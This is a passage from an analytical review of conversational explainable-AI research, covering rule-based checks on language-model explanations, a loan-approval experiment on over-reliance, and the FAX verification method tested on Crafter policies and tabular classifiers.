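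The check found errors in 31 of 100 texts. He and Martens had generated four batches and deliberately started with the worst, so this rate is not typical. They then gave the error reports to a language model, which rewrote the texts. In the best setup, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. The reports identified only the feature and the kind of error, but the model could look up the correction in the table.

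The starting figure was 30 this time because the extracting model had read the same texts slightly differently. Reading is the weak point of the method because, unlike the mechanical comparison, it requires interpretation. For example, it is hard to tell whether a feature with a "slight" effect ranks above one with a "minor" effect. Having five language models read each text and taking a majority vote improved the results for four of the five models tested.

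Rules are useful here because they don't depend on what sounds sensible. For one student in the data, a lack of family support counted towards passing. The language model wrote that it counted against passing, as most people would expect, and the comparison with the table flagged the error. When He and Martens added a second reviewer to make the texts flow better, it sometimes suggested changes that contradicted the table, including reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense. With this reviewer, the number of texts with errors fell only from 30 to 28, and the accuracy of the ranks dropped from 90.5% to 86.0%.

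The check covers only rank, sign and value. One text about a football match said that having most of the possession had helped only slightly because possession doesn't guarantee good play. The SHAP table contains no reasons, so the language model must have added that one, and the check had nothing to compare it with. The check also doesn't test whether the SHAP values describe the target model well.

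SimXAI has no such check, but a program could compare the reply with the result that SimXAI's functions produce. A what-if answer would be easier to check than a SHAP text, because it contains little more than a feature, a new value and a prediction. Developers could also print the tool's figures under the reply, which would restore some of what TalkToModel's templates provided to users.

### Who decides that an answer is good enough?

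*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the checking to the user. It also uses a language model that calls tools, but first it shows the user a plan listing the tools in order. The user can add, remove or rearrange tools and, if the plan includes a prediction, correct the input values before the plan runs. Afterwards, the user can look at what each tool returned.

The language model can still go wrong after the user has approved a good plan. In one trial, ECHO had access to the full structure of a decision tree that predicted heart disease, but failed to work out from it that a blood pressure of 110 would change one person's prediction. Running the tree showed that it would. Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge that the same plan may give a correct answer on one run and not on another. They see this as a reason to keep a person involved, so that the language model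 can try again "until the answer is satisfactory". They had not yet tested ECHO with users.

Nguyen and colleagues object that a user is likely to be satisfied with any plausible answer, even if it misrepresents the model. Repeated attempts could make this worse, because each one is another chance to get the answer the user expects. Someone who expects family support to help students might reject the accurate answer about the student above, ask again, and stop at the first answer that reverses the effect.

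The objection is weaker against the rest of ECHO's design. Users know what they meant to ask, even if they don't know how the target model behaves. Someone who saw "BMI: 105" before the prediction ran could have changed BMI to glucose without knowing anything about the classifier. So it makes sense to have the user confirm the question and a program compare the reply with the tool's output.

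## A loan-approval experiment on understanding, trust and over-reliance

If users are satisfied with any plausible answer, explanations could make them more willing to follow a model when it is wrong. In an experiment on loan decisions, however, He and colleagues predicted that people who could ask about a model in a chat would understand it better than people using a dashboard, and would therefore be more selective about following its advice. They preregistered these hypotheses, recording them before collecting data.

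Each participant judged ten loan applicants. For each one, they saw 11 details, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. At both stages they said how confident they were and named the three details that had mattered most to their decision. The participants came from an online platform, and more than three quarters had no background in machine learning. They earned £4, plus 5p for each correct decision.

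He and colleagues chose the ten applicants so that the AI would judge seven correctly. In a pilot study, 20 people working without the AI were correct about 60% of the time, so its advice was useful. The model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions, so not all of its mistakes were borderline cases.

All 306 participants saw the AI's predictions, but the explanations differed between five groups:

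- 61 people got no explanation.
- 61 had a dashboard with a tab for each of five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries.
- 62 reached the same methods through a rule-based chat, where they picked set questions with buttons and menus.
- 61 used a version of that chat that brought up the three features they had named at first and showed how these fared in the explanations. The aim was to make people question their own criteria.
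- 61 could type anything to a GPT-4 agent, which chose a method, ran it and put the result into words.

The GPT-4 group was not part of the preregistered study. In a follow-up, He and colleagues added it and recruited its participants separately, so comparisons between this group and the others provide weaker evidence than comparisons among the first four groups.

### Measuring over-reliance

A participant's final score doesn't show how they used the advice. Counting how often people agree with wrong advice doesn't show it either, because they may have made the same mistake on their own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed recording an answer before the advice and another after it, and looking only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of the two is then right, which gives two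 measures:

correct AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

correct self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Over-reliance appears as low correct self-reliance, and under-reliance as low correct AI reliance.

Suppose a participant's first answers are right for six of the ten applicants. She is wrong about three of the seven applicants the AI gets right, and right about two of the three it gets wrong. After seeing the AI's advice, she corrects two of those three mistakes, so her correct AI reliance is 2/3. She keeps one of those two correct answers, so her correct self-reliance is 1/2. She finishes with seven right answers.

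Another participant with the same first answers copies the AI every time. He also finishes with seven correct answers, but his correct AI reliance is 1 and his correct self-reliance is 0.

Copying an AI's answers can be reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if nobody can detect an AI's errors, people should always follow it when it is more accurate than they are. Judging reliance case by case makes sense only if people can detect some of the errors. Explanations should help them do this by showing which predictions to doubt.

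According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), little research has examined whether these measures are valid across domains. In the loan study, the AI was wrong about only three applicants. Each person's correct self-reliance therefore depends on three decisions at most, which makes the group averages more informative than any individual's score.

### More agreement, but not more accuracy

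| | No explanation | Dashboard | Rule-based chat | Chat raising user's criteria | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Correct AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Correct self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
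| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Every group with explanations agreed with the AI more often than the group without them, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All five groups did worse than the 70% they would have scored by copying the AI.

People with explanations were much less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Correct self-reliance was 57% without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 agent. He and colleagues had predicted that chat would lead to more appropriate reliance than the dashboard, but the results did not support this.

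The study is much better evidence about the effects of explanations than about the effects of conversation. Correct self-reliance was significantly lower in all four groups with explanations than in the group without them. But it did not differ significantly between the rule-based chat (23%) and the dashboard (29%). Only the GPT-4 agent did significantly worse than the dashboard, and that comparison comes from the follow-up.

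One apparent benefit of the rule-based chat was that its users accepted correct advice 60% of the time, compared with 35% for people without explanations. He and colleagues count this as a significant improvement, but the overall test for this measure gave p = 0.026, which misses the threshold of p < 0.0125 they had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

The GPT-4 and dashboard groups both adopted the AI's answer in 57% of disagreements, but the GPT-4 group was more likely to give up a correct answer. People in that group may have been worse at choosing which advice to accept, rather than more compliant in general.

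A rough check suggests that no group was good at judging when to follow the AI. Someone who switched to the AI's answer in 57% of disagreements, regardless of whether it was right, would on average have a correct AI reliance of 57% and a correct self-reliance of 43%. Those add up to 100%, and someone who could tell good advice from bad would have a higher total. In the loan study, the totals range from 92% without explanations down to 59% with the GPT-4 agent. These totals may be too low, because some people never faced one of the two situations, and counting them as zero would lower the averages. Still, nothing here suggests that explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

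One likely reason is that the tools explained each prediction whether or not it was correct. SHAP can accurately list the features behind a mistaken refusal, but the list won't show that the refusal was a mistake. More faithful explanations alone would not solve this problem. The user would also need a reason to doubt the model, such as knowing that one of the listed features should not matter.

Other experiments have produced a similar pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to more correct AI reliance than feature-only explanations, but less correct self-reliance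 than no explanation.

Explanations can also lead people to rely on an AI too little. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with advice from an AI. Explanations shown with confidence scores made them better at rejecting wrong advice but worse at accepting correct advice. Explanations often seem to change how willing people are to follow an AI in general, without making them better at judging when to follow it.

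### Did the chat improve understanding?

In their abstract, He and colleagues write that a conversational interface can give people a better understanding of the AI, and more trust in it, than a dashboard can. Their hypothesis tests don't support the claim about understanding and offer little support for the claim about trust.

To measure understanding, He and colleagues asked participants whether the explanations had clarified which features were influential, whether they could see why the system gave particular explanations, and whether their understanding had improved over the ten tasks. The dashboard and the two rule-based chats did not differ significantly on any of these ratings, so the researchers found no support for the hypothesis.

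He and colleagues measured trust with three scales from an established questionnaire. People who had the dashboard or a rule-based chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. But the hypothesis was that chat would lead to more trust than the dashboard, and the two did not differ significantly on any of the three scales. They describe this as partial support, which seems generous. The claims in the abstract appear to rest on small differences in the averages that could be due to chance.

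The only significant difference in understanding was that the GPT-4 group scored lower than the dashboard group and both rule-based chat groups on what He and colleagues call objective feature understanding. They calculated this score from the three features that participants named. The feature that SHAP ranked first was worth 11 points, the second 10, and so on down to 1, and features that a participant listed earlier counted for more. Someone who named SHAP's top three in the right order got full marks.

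"Objective" here means agreement with SHAP's ranking. A SHAP ranking depends on the baseline and on how the method fills in missing features, as the earlier loan example showed, so a low score doesn't prove that someone misunderstood the model.

A more basic problem with the measure is that participants named the features that had influenced their own decisions, not the ones they thought had influenced the AI. A person who noticed something the AI had underweighted, and rightly rejected its advice, could lose points. People with higher scores agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.47) and were somewhat more accurate (0.33), but they were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong (−0.30). The score may partly measure how far people had adopted the AI's way of deciding.

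The GPT-4 group's low score still needs an explanation, because its members looked at SHAP results significantly more often than people using the rule-based chats did. Perhaps GPT-4's prose made the ranking harder to see than a chart did, or GPT-4 sometimes misreported the ranking. He and colleagues studied the effects of the interfaces, not the quality of the explanations, so their results can't show whether either possibility is right.

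### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands a complex system better than one does. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002, when they found that people rated their knowledge of devices and natural phenomena lower after trying to explain how these worked. Researchers have found it in people's understanding of bicycles, crossbows, tides and rainbows. It is weaker for plain facts such as the names of capitals, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they know them.

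One proposed cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they also know how the parts work together. Shapley values seem likely to encourage this assumption. A user who learns that income and credit history mattered may feel that the decision makes sense, without knowing that income counts only for people with a good credit history.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested directly for the illusion, using the same loan dataset as He and colleagues. They showed 16 loan requests to non-technical users, 40 under supervision and another 107 online. Each request came with a predicted risk of default and colours marking the SHAP values of its features. Participants rated how well they understood the model, answered questions that tested their understanding, and then rated it again. Their ratings fell after they answered the questions.

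He and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding at the end of the study, but did not run this before-and-after test, in which people explain the model and then rate themselves again. Their main evidence for an illusion is a set of correlations. People were less likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice if they felt they understood the influential features better (−0.29) or found the explanations more useful (−0.30) or clearer (−0.24).

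An illusion of understanding created by the explanations would produce correlations like these, but so would a general tendency to trust. Participants who said they tended to trust automated systems also rated their own understanding and the explanations more highly, and were less likely to resist wrong advice.

The GPT-4 results fit this explanation particularly poorly. If fluent conversation had strengthened the illusion, participants in the GPT-4 group should have felt that they understood the AI especially well. But their ratings of the explanations did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, and their trust ratings tended to be slightly lower than those of the dashboard and rule-based chat groups. He and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 group's confidence rose more after seeing the advice and explanations, but the groups' average confidence did not differ significantly.

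Another possibility is that people overestimated the AI rather than their own understanding of it. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), participants judged a model that answered questions about images. When it answered incorrectly, explanations raised the median rating of its overall competence from 1 to 2.

In the conversation logs, GPT-4 users sent 1,946 messages, and some users asked the agent for its opinion, for example on whether an applicant was creditworthy. If the agent repeated the AI's prediction, these users may also have taken this as a second opinion. Testing this would require comparing people who asked for an opinion with people who didn't, or preventing the agent from giving one.

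The illusion is a reasonable explanation for the over-reliance, and Chromik and colleagues' results make it more plausible, but the loan study doesn't establish it. The cause matters to designers because different causes call for different remedies. If people overestimate their own understanding, testing them on it might help. If they mistake the agent's reply for independent confirmation, the agent should make clear that it is only reporting the model's prediction.

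User ratings would not reveal the problem in either case. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's written explanations to charts raised 128 people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Such ratings can't show whether people actually understood more or whether the extra trust was deserved.

### People who did better than a flawed model

People can sometimes improve on a model's predictions when its mistakes are easier to recognise. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues had 42 people predict how many bikes a rental service would hire out, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They trained the model on too little data so that it would make noticeable errors. For instance, it predicted more rentals when the wind was very strong.

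The prediction model added up a separate contribution for each feature, and all participants could see these contributions as curves. Half of them could also question a language-model assistant that had access to the prediction model. The others had a fixed page of questions and answers about how to read the curves.

Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true figure after each one. They then predicted rentals for new cases without feedback or help from the assistant or the page. Their predictions were off by an average of 99.31 rentals, while the model's were off by 120.56.

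| | Chat assistant | Fixed questions and answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 100.73 | 97.87 | Model: 120.56 |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | Guessing: 20% |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | Guessing: 17% |

The chat assistant made no significant difference to any of the three measures. The study took 74 minutes on average, but many participants made little use of the help, so it was not a strong test of what a long conversation could do. The curves may also have been clear enough that people had little need to ask questions.

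The study shows that the chat had no large advantage over the fixed page, but a moderate one remains possible. Judging from the published test statistic, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 rentals in favour of the chat to 15 in favour of the fixed page. An effect of 10 would matter, since people beat the model by only about 21 rentals. Kruschel and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the observed difference was so small.

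The study also can't show that explanations were why people beat the model. It had no group without help, and everyone saw the curves and got feedback during practice. Participants could have relied on common sense about cycling in the wind, or learned from feedback when to adjust the model's figure. They did better than chance at identifying where the model went wrong, but missed about two thirds of its weak spots.

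The bike participants knew from the start that the model was inaccurate, saw many of its errors and were predicting something familiar, whereas the loan participants had only a short tutorial and a practice example before they began. People may need to see a model fail before an explanation can help them predict when it will fail again, but these results don't show whether seeing errors would be enough on its own.

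Conversation had no clear advantage in a much smaller comparison either. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) gave five people with healthcare backgrounds a chat and a dashboard that used the same model and explanation methods. The participants found the chat easier to start with but liked seeing information about the patient and the whole model together on the dashboard. All three who gave interviews wanted the two combined. Five people are too few to show which works better, but their comments suggest that the choice depends on the task. TalkToModel's large advantage over a dashboard came from tasks where people had to look up a result.

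### Which remedies have researchers tested?

He and colleagues tested one remedy, the chat that raised the user's own criteria. It had no significant effect on trust or reliance compared with the ordinary rule-based chat. Correct self-reliance was 26% with this chat and 23% with the ordinary one, while correct AI reliance was 52% and 60%. Comparing their own reasons with the AI's may not help users if the AI's always sound better.

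Cognitive forcing, a stricter approach, makes people think about a decision before they can accept the advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that this can reduce over-reliance but also increases under-reliance, and that training people about AI helps only some of them. The loan study already required everyone to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but over-reliance persisted.

Changing the wording of answers has had some success in reducing over-reliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, and rejected more wrong answers when it gave sources. Questions designed to make people reason about an answer also helped them spot flawed claims. However, explanations could increase reliance, and both explanations and sources could make people less willing to ask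 follow-up questions, a drawback for a conversational system.

These experiments tested general answers from language models, so it isn't obvious how the findings apply to questions about a classifier. A source for a medical fact is a document the user can read. The closest equivalent for a claim about a classifier is probably the tool's output, which shows what the model did but not whether its prediction was right.

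Designers often suggest warning users about a chatbot's possible errors, but good evidence that warnings help is harder to find. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) studied 34 people using a chatbot that suggested ways to lower a predicted risk of heart disease. About 65% of those who had used such chatbots before checked its suggestions against the accompanying charts, compared with 29% of novices. Bhattacharya and colleagues thought this meant novices might over-rely on the chatbot, and recommended warning them. However, they did not measure over-reliance or test a warning. They also saw no invented answers in the conversations, so accepting the advice without checking may have done the novices little harm.

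The evidence for Explanation Navigator, the chatbot that tells users what an explanation can't show, is stronger but addresses a narrower question. Xuan and colleagues wrote a description of each explanation method that states what it is for, how it works and what users can't conclude from it. A language model compares each question with the description of the explanation on screen to determine whether that explanation can answer it.

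This design came from the nine interviews, in which giving people more explanations sometimes made a misunderstanding worse. One participant judged how important features were from the shape of a curve that shows how a prediction changes as one feature varies. Such a curve doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to the current prediction. When a SHAP chart on the dashboard seemed to support the participant's conclusion, they took this as proof that they had read the curve correctly.

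In the online test, some questions were impossible to answer from the explanation provided, and participants had to recognise this:

| Explanation shown | Explanation alone | Chatbot points out limits | Chatbot also gives a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% recognised | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves for one applicant | 16.4% recognised | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The participants answered without the chatbot, so they had retained something from their earlier conversations with it. As with feature importance, a general increase in suspicion can't explain the whole effect with the curves, because the full chatbot also improved accuracy on the answerable questions by 13 percentage points.

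People's ratings barely reflected this. Those who saw only the explanation found it about as easy to understand as those who used the full chatbot, although they missed most of the explanation's limits. This is closer to an illusion of understanding than anything in the loan study, because it compares what people believed about an explanation with what they could correctly infer from it.

But Xuan and colleagues tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether they followed wrong advice. Participants didn't have to decide whether an applicant deserved more credit, and the chatbot's warnings covered what the explanations left out, not when the model might be wrong. A user could learn what a SHAP chart shows and still accept a wrong prediction because the chart makes it look reasonable. To test whether the chatbot reduces over-reliance, researchers would need to add it to an experiment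 like the loan study, in which people answer first, see advice that is sometimes wrong, and then decide whether to change their answers.

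## Faithful Agentic XAI: checking each claim against the model

Explanation Navigator warns about what an explanation leaves out, but it doesn't check whether the explanation itself is correct. Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), which Kim and colleagues released in May 2026 and revised that November, adds this check. "Agentic" means that a language model decides which explanation tools to run, as in SimXAI. FAX compares an answer with the target model, not just with the tool's output as He and Martens' rule-based check does. It splits a draft answer into claims, works out what the model should do if each claim is true, and runs the model to see whether it does.

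Its main target models play Crafter, a video game that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* as a simplified relative of Minecraft. The player explores a randomly generated two-dimensional world, finds food and water, fights monsters and builds tools. At each step it chooses one of 17 actions, such as moving left, sleeping or making a stone pickaxe. The trained program that makes these choices is called a policy.

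### Testing a claim about a stone pickaxe

One of Kim and colleagues' examples is about a stone pickaxe. Suppose a user asks why a policy has just made one, and the draft answer is that it had the materials and wanted to mine iron. The part about iron sounds right because a player can't collect iron without a stone pickaxe, as the list of requirements in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows. Anyone who knew the game could give this reason without seeing the policy play. But Crafter's standard reward also includes a point for making the pickaxe for the first time, so a policy could learn to make one without having any use for iron.

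In FAX, as in other agentic systems, the language model reads the question, the game state and the policy's action, calls tools such as SHAP or a summary of the game so far, and writes a draft. FAX then requires the language model to check that draft.

It first splits the draft into claims it can test separately. One claim here is that the policy makes the pickaxe because it has the materials, and the other is that it does so to get iron.

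For each claim, it then looks through the tool results for evidence. Its instructions include a warning that SHAP and the game summary can be noisy, and that an attribution alone can't establish a cause. A high SHAP score for the stone in the player's inventory would weakly support the first claim. The second claim might have no evidence, because the language model added it from general knowledge of the game.

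Next, the language model plans up to three tests per claim. It has to write down in advance what the policy should do if the claim is true and what result would count against it. The tests edit the game state, for example by changing the amount of wood in the inventory or the contents of a particular square on the map. If there is iron in view, two tests of the second claim might be:

| Edit | If the policy wants the pickaxe for iron | What would count against this |
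|---|---|---|
| Replace the iron with grass | It does something else | It still makes the pickaxe |
| Put a stone pickaxe in the inventory and leave the iron | It heads for the iron | It makes another pickaxe |

The policy then runs on each edited state. Kim and colleagues don't report in their text how it responded in this example, but FAX has a rule for each outcome. If the policy still makes the pickaxe with no iron in view, the language model should mark the claim as falsified. It can then drop the claim or rewrite it to say that the policy makes a stone pickaxe whether or not iron is in view. If both tests come out as predicted, the claim is supported and stays in the answer. If the results are mixed, the language model should call the claim partially supported or inconclusive and qualify it.

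Even a supported claim could be wrong about the policy's purpose. Each test returns only the policy's next action, while "to get iron" is about what it will do later. Ore occurs in Crafter's mountains, so a policy might make pickaxes near iron only because it usually made them in the mountains during training. FAX therefore instructs the language model not to treat a claim as proved just because a few tests failed to refute it.

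### Tools whose results are true but narrow

During these checks, the language model can use only what Kim and colleagues call *inherently faithful tools*. A tool qualifies if running the target model can settle whether its central statement is true, and if the tool reports the result of that run. If π is the policy and s′ is an edited state, the statement "in state s′, the policy chooses action a" is true exactly when

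π(s′) = a

FAX has two such tools. One edits the state and returns the policy's output, π(s′). The other searches for a counterfactual, a changed state in which the policy acts differently, and accepts a candidate only after running the policy on it to confirm that the action changes.

SHAP doesn't qualify, because no single run of the model can confirm a Shapley value.

Each result from an inherently faithful tool applies to only one edit of one state. In the invented lending model, for example, losing a high income takes 30 points from one applicant but none from people with a poor credit history. Kim and colleagues point out that a valid counterfactual doesn't prove a unique cause or a stable rule. An edit that creates an impossible state, or changes several relevant things at once, should count as inconclusive.

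SHAP and game summaries are broader, so FAX uses them to suggest claims and uses the narrower tools to test those claims. The guarantee applies only to what the tools return. The language model still chooses the edits, interprets the results and writes the final answer, so keeping that answer faithful to the tools' output remains a separate problem.

### Three policies with different rewards

To test FAX, Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench around three policies, which they trained with different rewards and named diamond, hoarder and pacifist. Each of the benchmark's 41 scenarios combines one policy, one moment in a game and one question. Ten questions are about the policy's plans, ten are about why it did something, eleven are "what if" questions, and ten are about when it would do something, such as attack a monster.

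Several questions recur across the policies. For example, "Why does the model collect wood?" is asked once about each of the three. Someone who knew only the game might give the same answer each time, but the correct answer may differ between policies. Kim and colleagues show two policies that choose the same action in the same state but follow different learned rules.

A second language model, the evaluator, reads each explanation and derives five predictions from it. Each prediction pairs an edit to the game state with the action the policy should then take. The policy runs on the edited states, and the explanation's faithfulness score is the share of predictions that are correct. This is a form of counterfactual simulatability. Kim and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, both to write and to evaluate the explanations, and repeated the scoring with the smaller Qwen3-8B.

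| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness, Qwen3-32B evaluator | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Agent with tools but no fixed steps | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| FAX without verification | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Dashboard | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.28 |

With the larger evaluator, FAX scored more than twice as high for faithfulness as any alternative. The same agent without verification scored 0.17, but language-model judges gave it 0.99 for fluency, 0.99 for relevance and 0.90 for informativeness. FAX got 0.97, 0.98 and 0.90. The judges' ratings therefore didn't show which agent's answers would better predict the policy's behaviour. The equal informativeness scores also suggest that FAX didn't become more faithful simply by saying less.

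Kim and colleagues also tested whether any second look at the draft would have helped. They asked the language model to reflect on its draft and decide what to keep, revise or remove, without telling it to identify claims or plan tests. It never called a tool in the 123 runs, and the revised answers scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts. This is not surprising, because rereading gave the language model no new information about the policy. FAX scored 0.40 in this comparison and beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

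This comparison doesn't separate the effects of FAX's two main parts, splitting the draft into claims and running the policy again, because the reflecting model did neither. An agent that ran extra tests without first listing its claims might do nearly as well as FAX.

FAX scored 0.46 in the main evaluation and 0.40 in this one because the evaluator produced new predictions each time. The evaluator alone could therefore cause a difference of a few points between two methods, but the gap between 0.17 and 0.46 is much too large to explain this way.

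Even at 0.46, more than half of the predictions failed. Some of these failures may be weak evidence against the explanation, because the evaluator had to name the exact action. An explanation might correctly imply that a policy would stop attacking a zombie if its health were low, without revealing which of the other 16 actions it would choose. The evaluator can also misread the edited state. The lower scores when Qwen3-8B judged the same kind of answer suggest that this matters.

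A more serious concern is that FAX and its evaluator use the same kind of test. FAX can report in an answer that the policy still made a pickaxe after the iron disappeared. The evaluator's published instructions don't rule out edits that an answer already describes, so the evaluator could turn that result into a prediction that is almost certain to come true. Such a prediction is faithful, but it doesn't show that the explanation helps with new situations. Some of FAX's lead may therefore come from reporting its own test results. Scoring every explanation on the same set of edits, chosen in advance, would largely avoid this problem.

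Testing every method on the same edits would also make the comparison fairer. Currently, each explanation determines its own test, so one that makes strong claims may get a harder test than one that makes cautious claims.

### When general knowledge looks like knowledge of the model

Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on TalkToModel's three datasets, where guessing would score 0.5. TalkToModel averaged 0.65 and FAX 0.70, but a language model with no access to the classifier averaged 0.74.

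It could do this because a classifier trained on real records usually learns relationships that people already know about, such as the link between higher glucose and diabetes, or between a poor repayment record and bad credit risk. A language model trained on text about these subjects can write a generic explanation that leads to many correct predictions. Such an explanation would be wrong about the third of the invented lending models, in which losing a high income helps an applicant with a good credit history. Classifiers trained on real data may contain few such surprises, so a high score on them is weak evidence that an explanation reflects the classifier.

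Verification made little difference on these datasets either. FAX without it scored 0.71, one point more than the full version.

To make general knowledge less useful, Kim and colleagues removed from each dataset the feature that best matched common expectations, such as glucose, and retrained the classifiers. In this table, the first score in each pair is for the original classifier and the second is for the retrained one.

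| Dataset | TalkToModel | FAX | Language model without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.78, 0.44 |
| German credit | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.66 | 0.74, 0.66 |
| Reported average | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.74, 0.60 |

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure. Its table gives the language model an average of 0.60 after retraining, but its text gives 0.68. The three scores in the table average 0.63. The text also gives the COMPAS score as 0.54, while the table gives 0.44. Using 0.54 would make the average 0.66. All of these averages are below the original 0.74, but it is unclear how large the drop was and whether the language model did worse than guessing on COMPAS.

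The results differed by dataset. On the diabetes data, the language model did better after glucose was removed, tying with FAX. General knowledge could still be right about the other features, and the retrained classifier may have relied more on features such as BMI and age, whose effects are also easy to guess. FAX's average barely changed, which is some evidence that its answers depended on the classifier, not just on expectations. TalkToModel's average didn't change either.

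Language models can even reproduce another model's mistakes from general knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that sorted biographies by profession. In one condition, the language models received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct class would have scored 0.5. On several datasets the language models scored above 0.7, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts misled them.

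Adding explanations usually raised the scores only slightly, and very different explanations could do equally well. In a task that involved telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method linked the dentist class to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another mainly listed words that counted against that class, such as "Professor" and "Faculty", but both methods scored 0.712. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge was less useful.

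Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" forces the evaluator to learn what they mean, but Poché and colleagues found that it also rewards explanations for giving the names away. An explanation that only revealed which label meant "surgeon" scored higher than every real one. They recommend including an empty explanation like this as a control, and testing more often on cases the target model gets wrong.

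A more direct solution is to subtract the evaluator's accuracy without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues did this for self-explanations, on datasets that included the same diabetes records. Without an explanation, their predictor models were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. FAX's 0.70 falls within that range. The two studies used different target models and questions, so this doesn't show that FAX's explanations added nothing. But Kim and colleagues didn't test how well the evaluator predicted the classifier's behaviour without an explanation, so they can't show how much the explanations added.

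How much an explanation helps also depends on the evaluator's ability. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest predictors were right about 78% and 79% of the time without explanations and gained only 5 percentage points from them, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. The stronger predictors already had more relevant knowledge, so the explanations had less to add. In Crafter, by contrast, FAX's lead over the language model without tools was larger with the stronger evaluator (0.32, compared with 0.22). Knowing the game's rules doesn't show how a particular policy will act, and a stronger evaluator may be better at applying an explanation to a new game state. Kim and colleagues therefore seem right to treat Crafter as the better test, despite the problems with its scoring.

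### A checker can test only the claims it finds

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) provides separate evidence about checking claims. Kamalov trained models to predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Language models turned the predictions and their Shapley values into short reports for doctors. Some patients' records lacked a brain scan or another costly test, so the reports also covered whether getting that test would change the assessment.

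Kamalov could check these statements because the patients had taken the tests. He hid the results, had the language models write their reports, then restored the results and ran the prediction model again. A test counted as changing the assessment if its result moved the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points. When a statement failed this check, the language model received the reason and had up to three rounds to revise its report.

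With a fixed template but no checking, three open-weight models got 41% of these statements right. Checking raised this to 69%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, accuracy rose from 82% to 99.9%.

These improvements are less impressive than they look, because the same check both corrected the statements and scored them. A language model that kept revising until it passed would necessarily score high. The open-weight models also improved largely by making fewer wrong statements, which fell from about 2,830 to 1,000, while correct ones rose only from about 1,930 to 2,260. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan couldn't use this check, since it needs the result of the scan.

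The reports also said whether each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, and checking did not make these claims more accurate. The open-weight models got between 86% and 88% of them right with or without the checker. The rule-based checker didn't recognise most of them. In a sample of reports, it found 120 claims about the direction or ranking of features, while a language-model judge found 8,615. Checked reports were less likely to contain a wrong direction because they were shorter and made fewer such claims.

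FAX uses a language model to find the claims, which should work better than fixed rules on loosely worded text. But like fixed rules, the language model can miss a claim, which can then reach the user untested, with no sign of this in the final answer.

### Cost and use by people

FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question in Crafter, compared with 14,900 for the same agent without verification. Much of the increase comes from sending the growing conversation back to the language model at each step. Kim and colleagues consider the increase acceptable where faithful explanations matter, though users would also have to wait for the extra steps.

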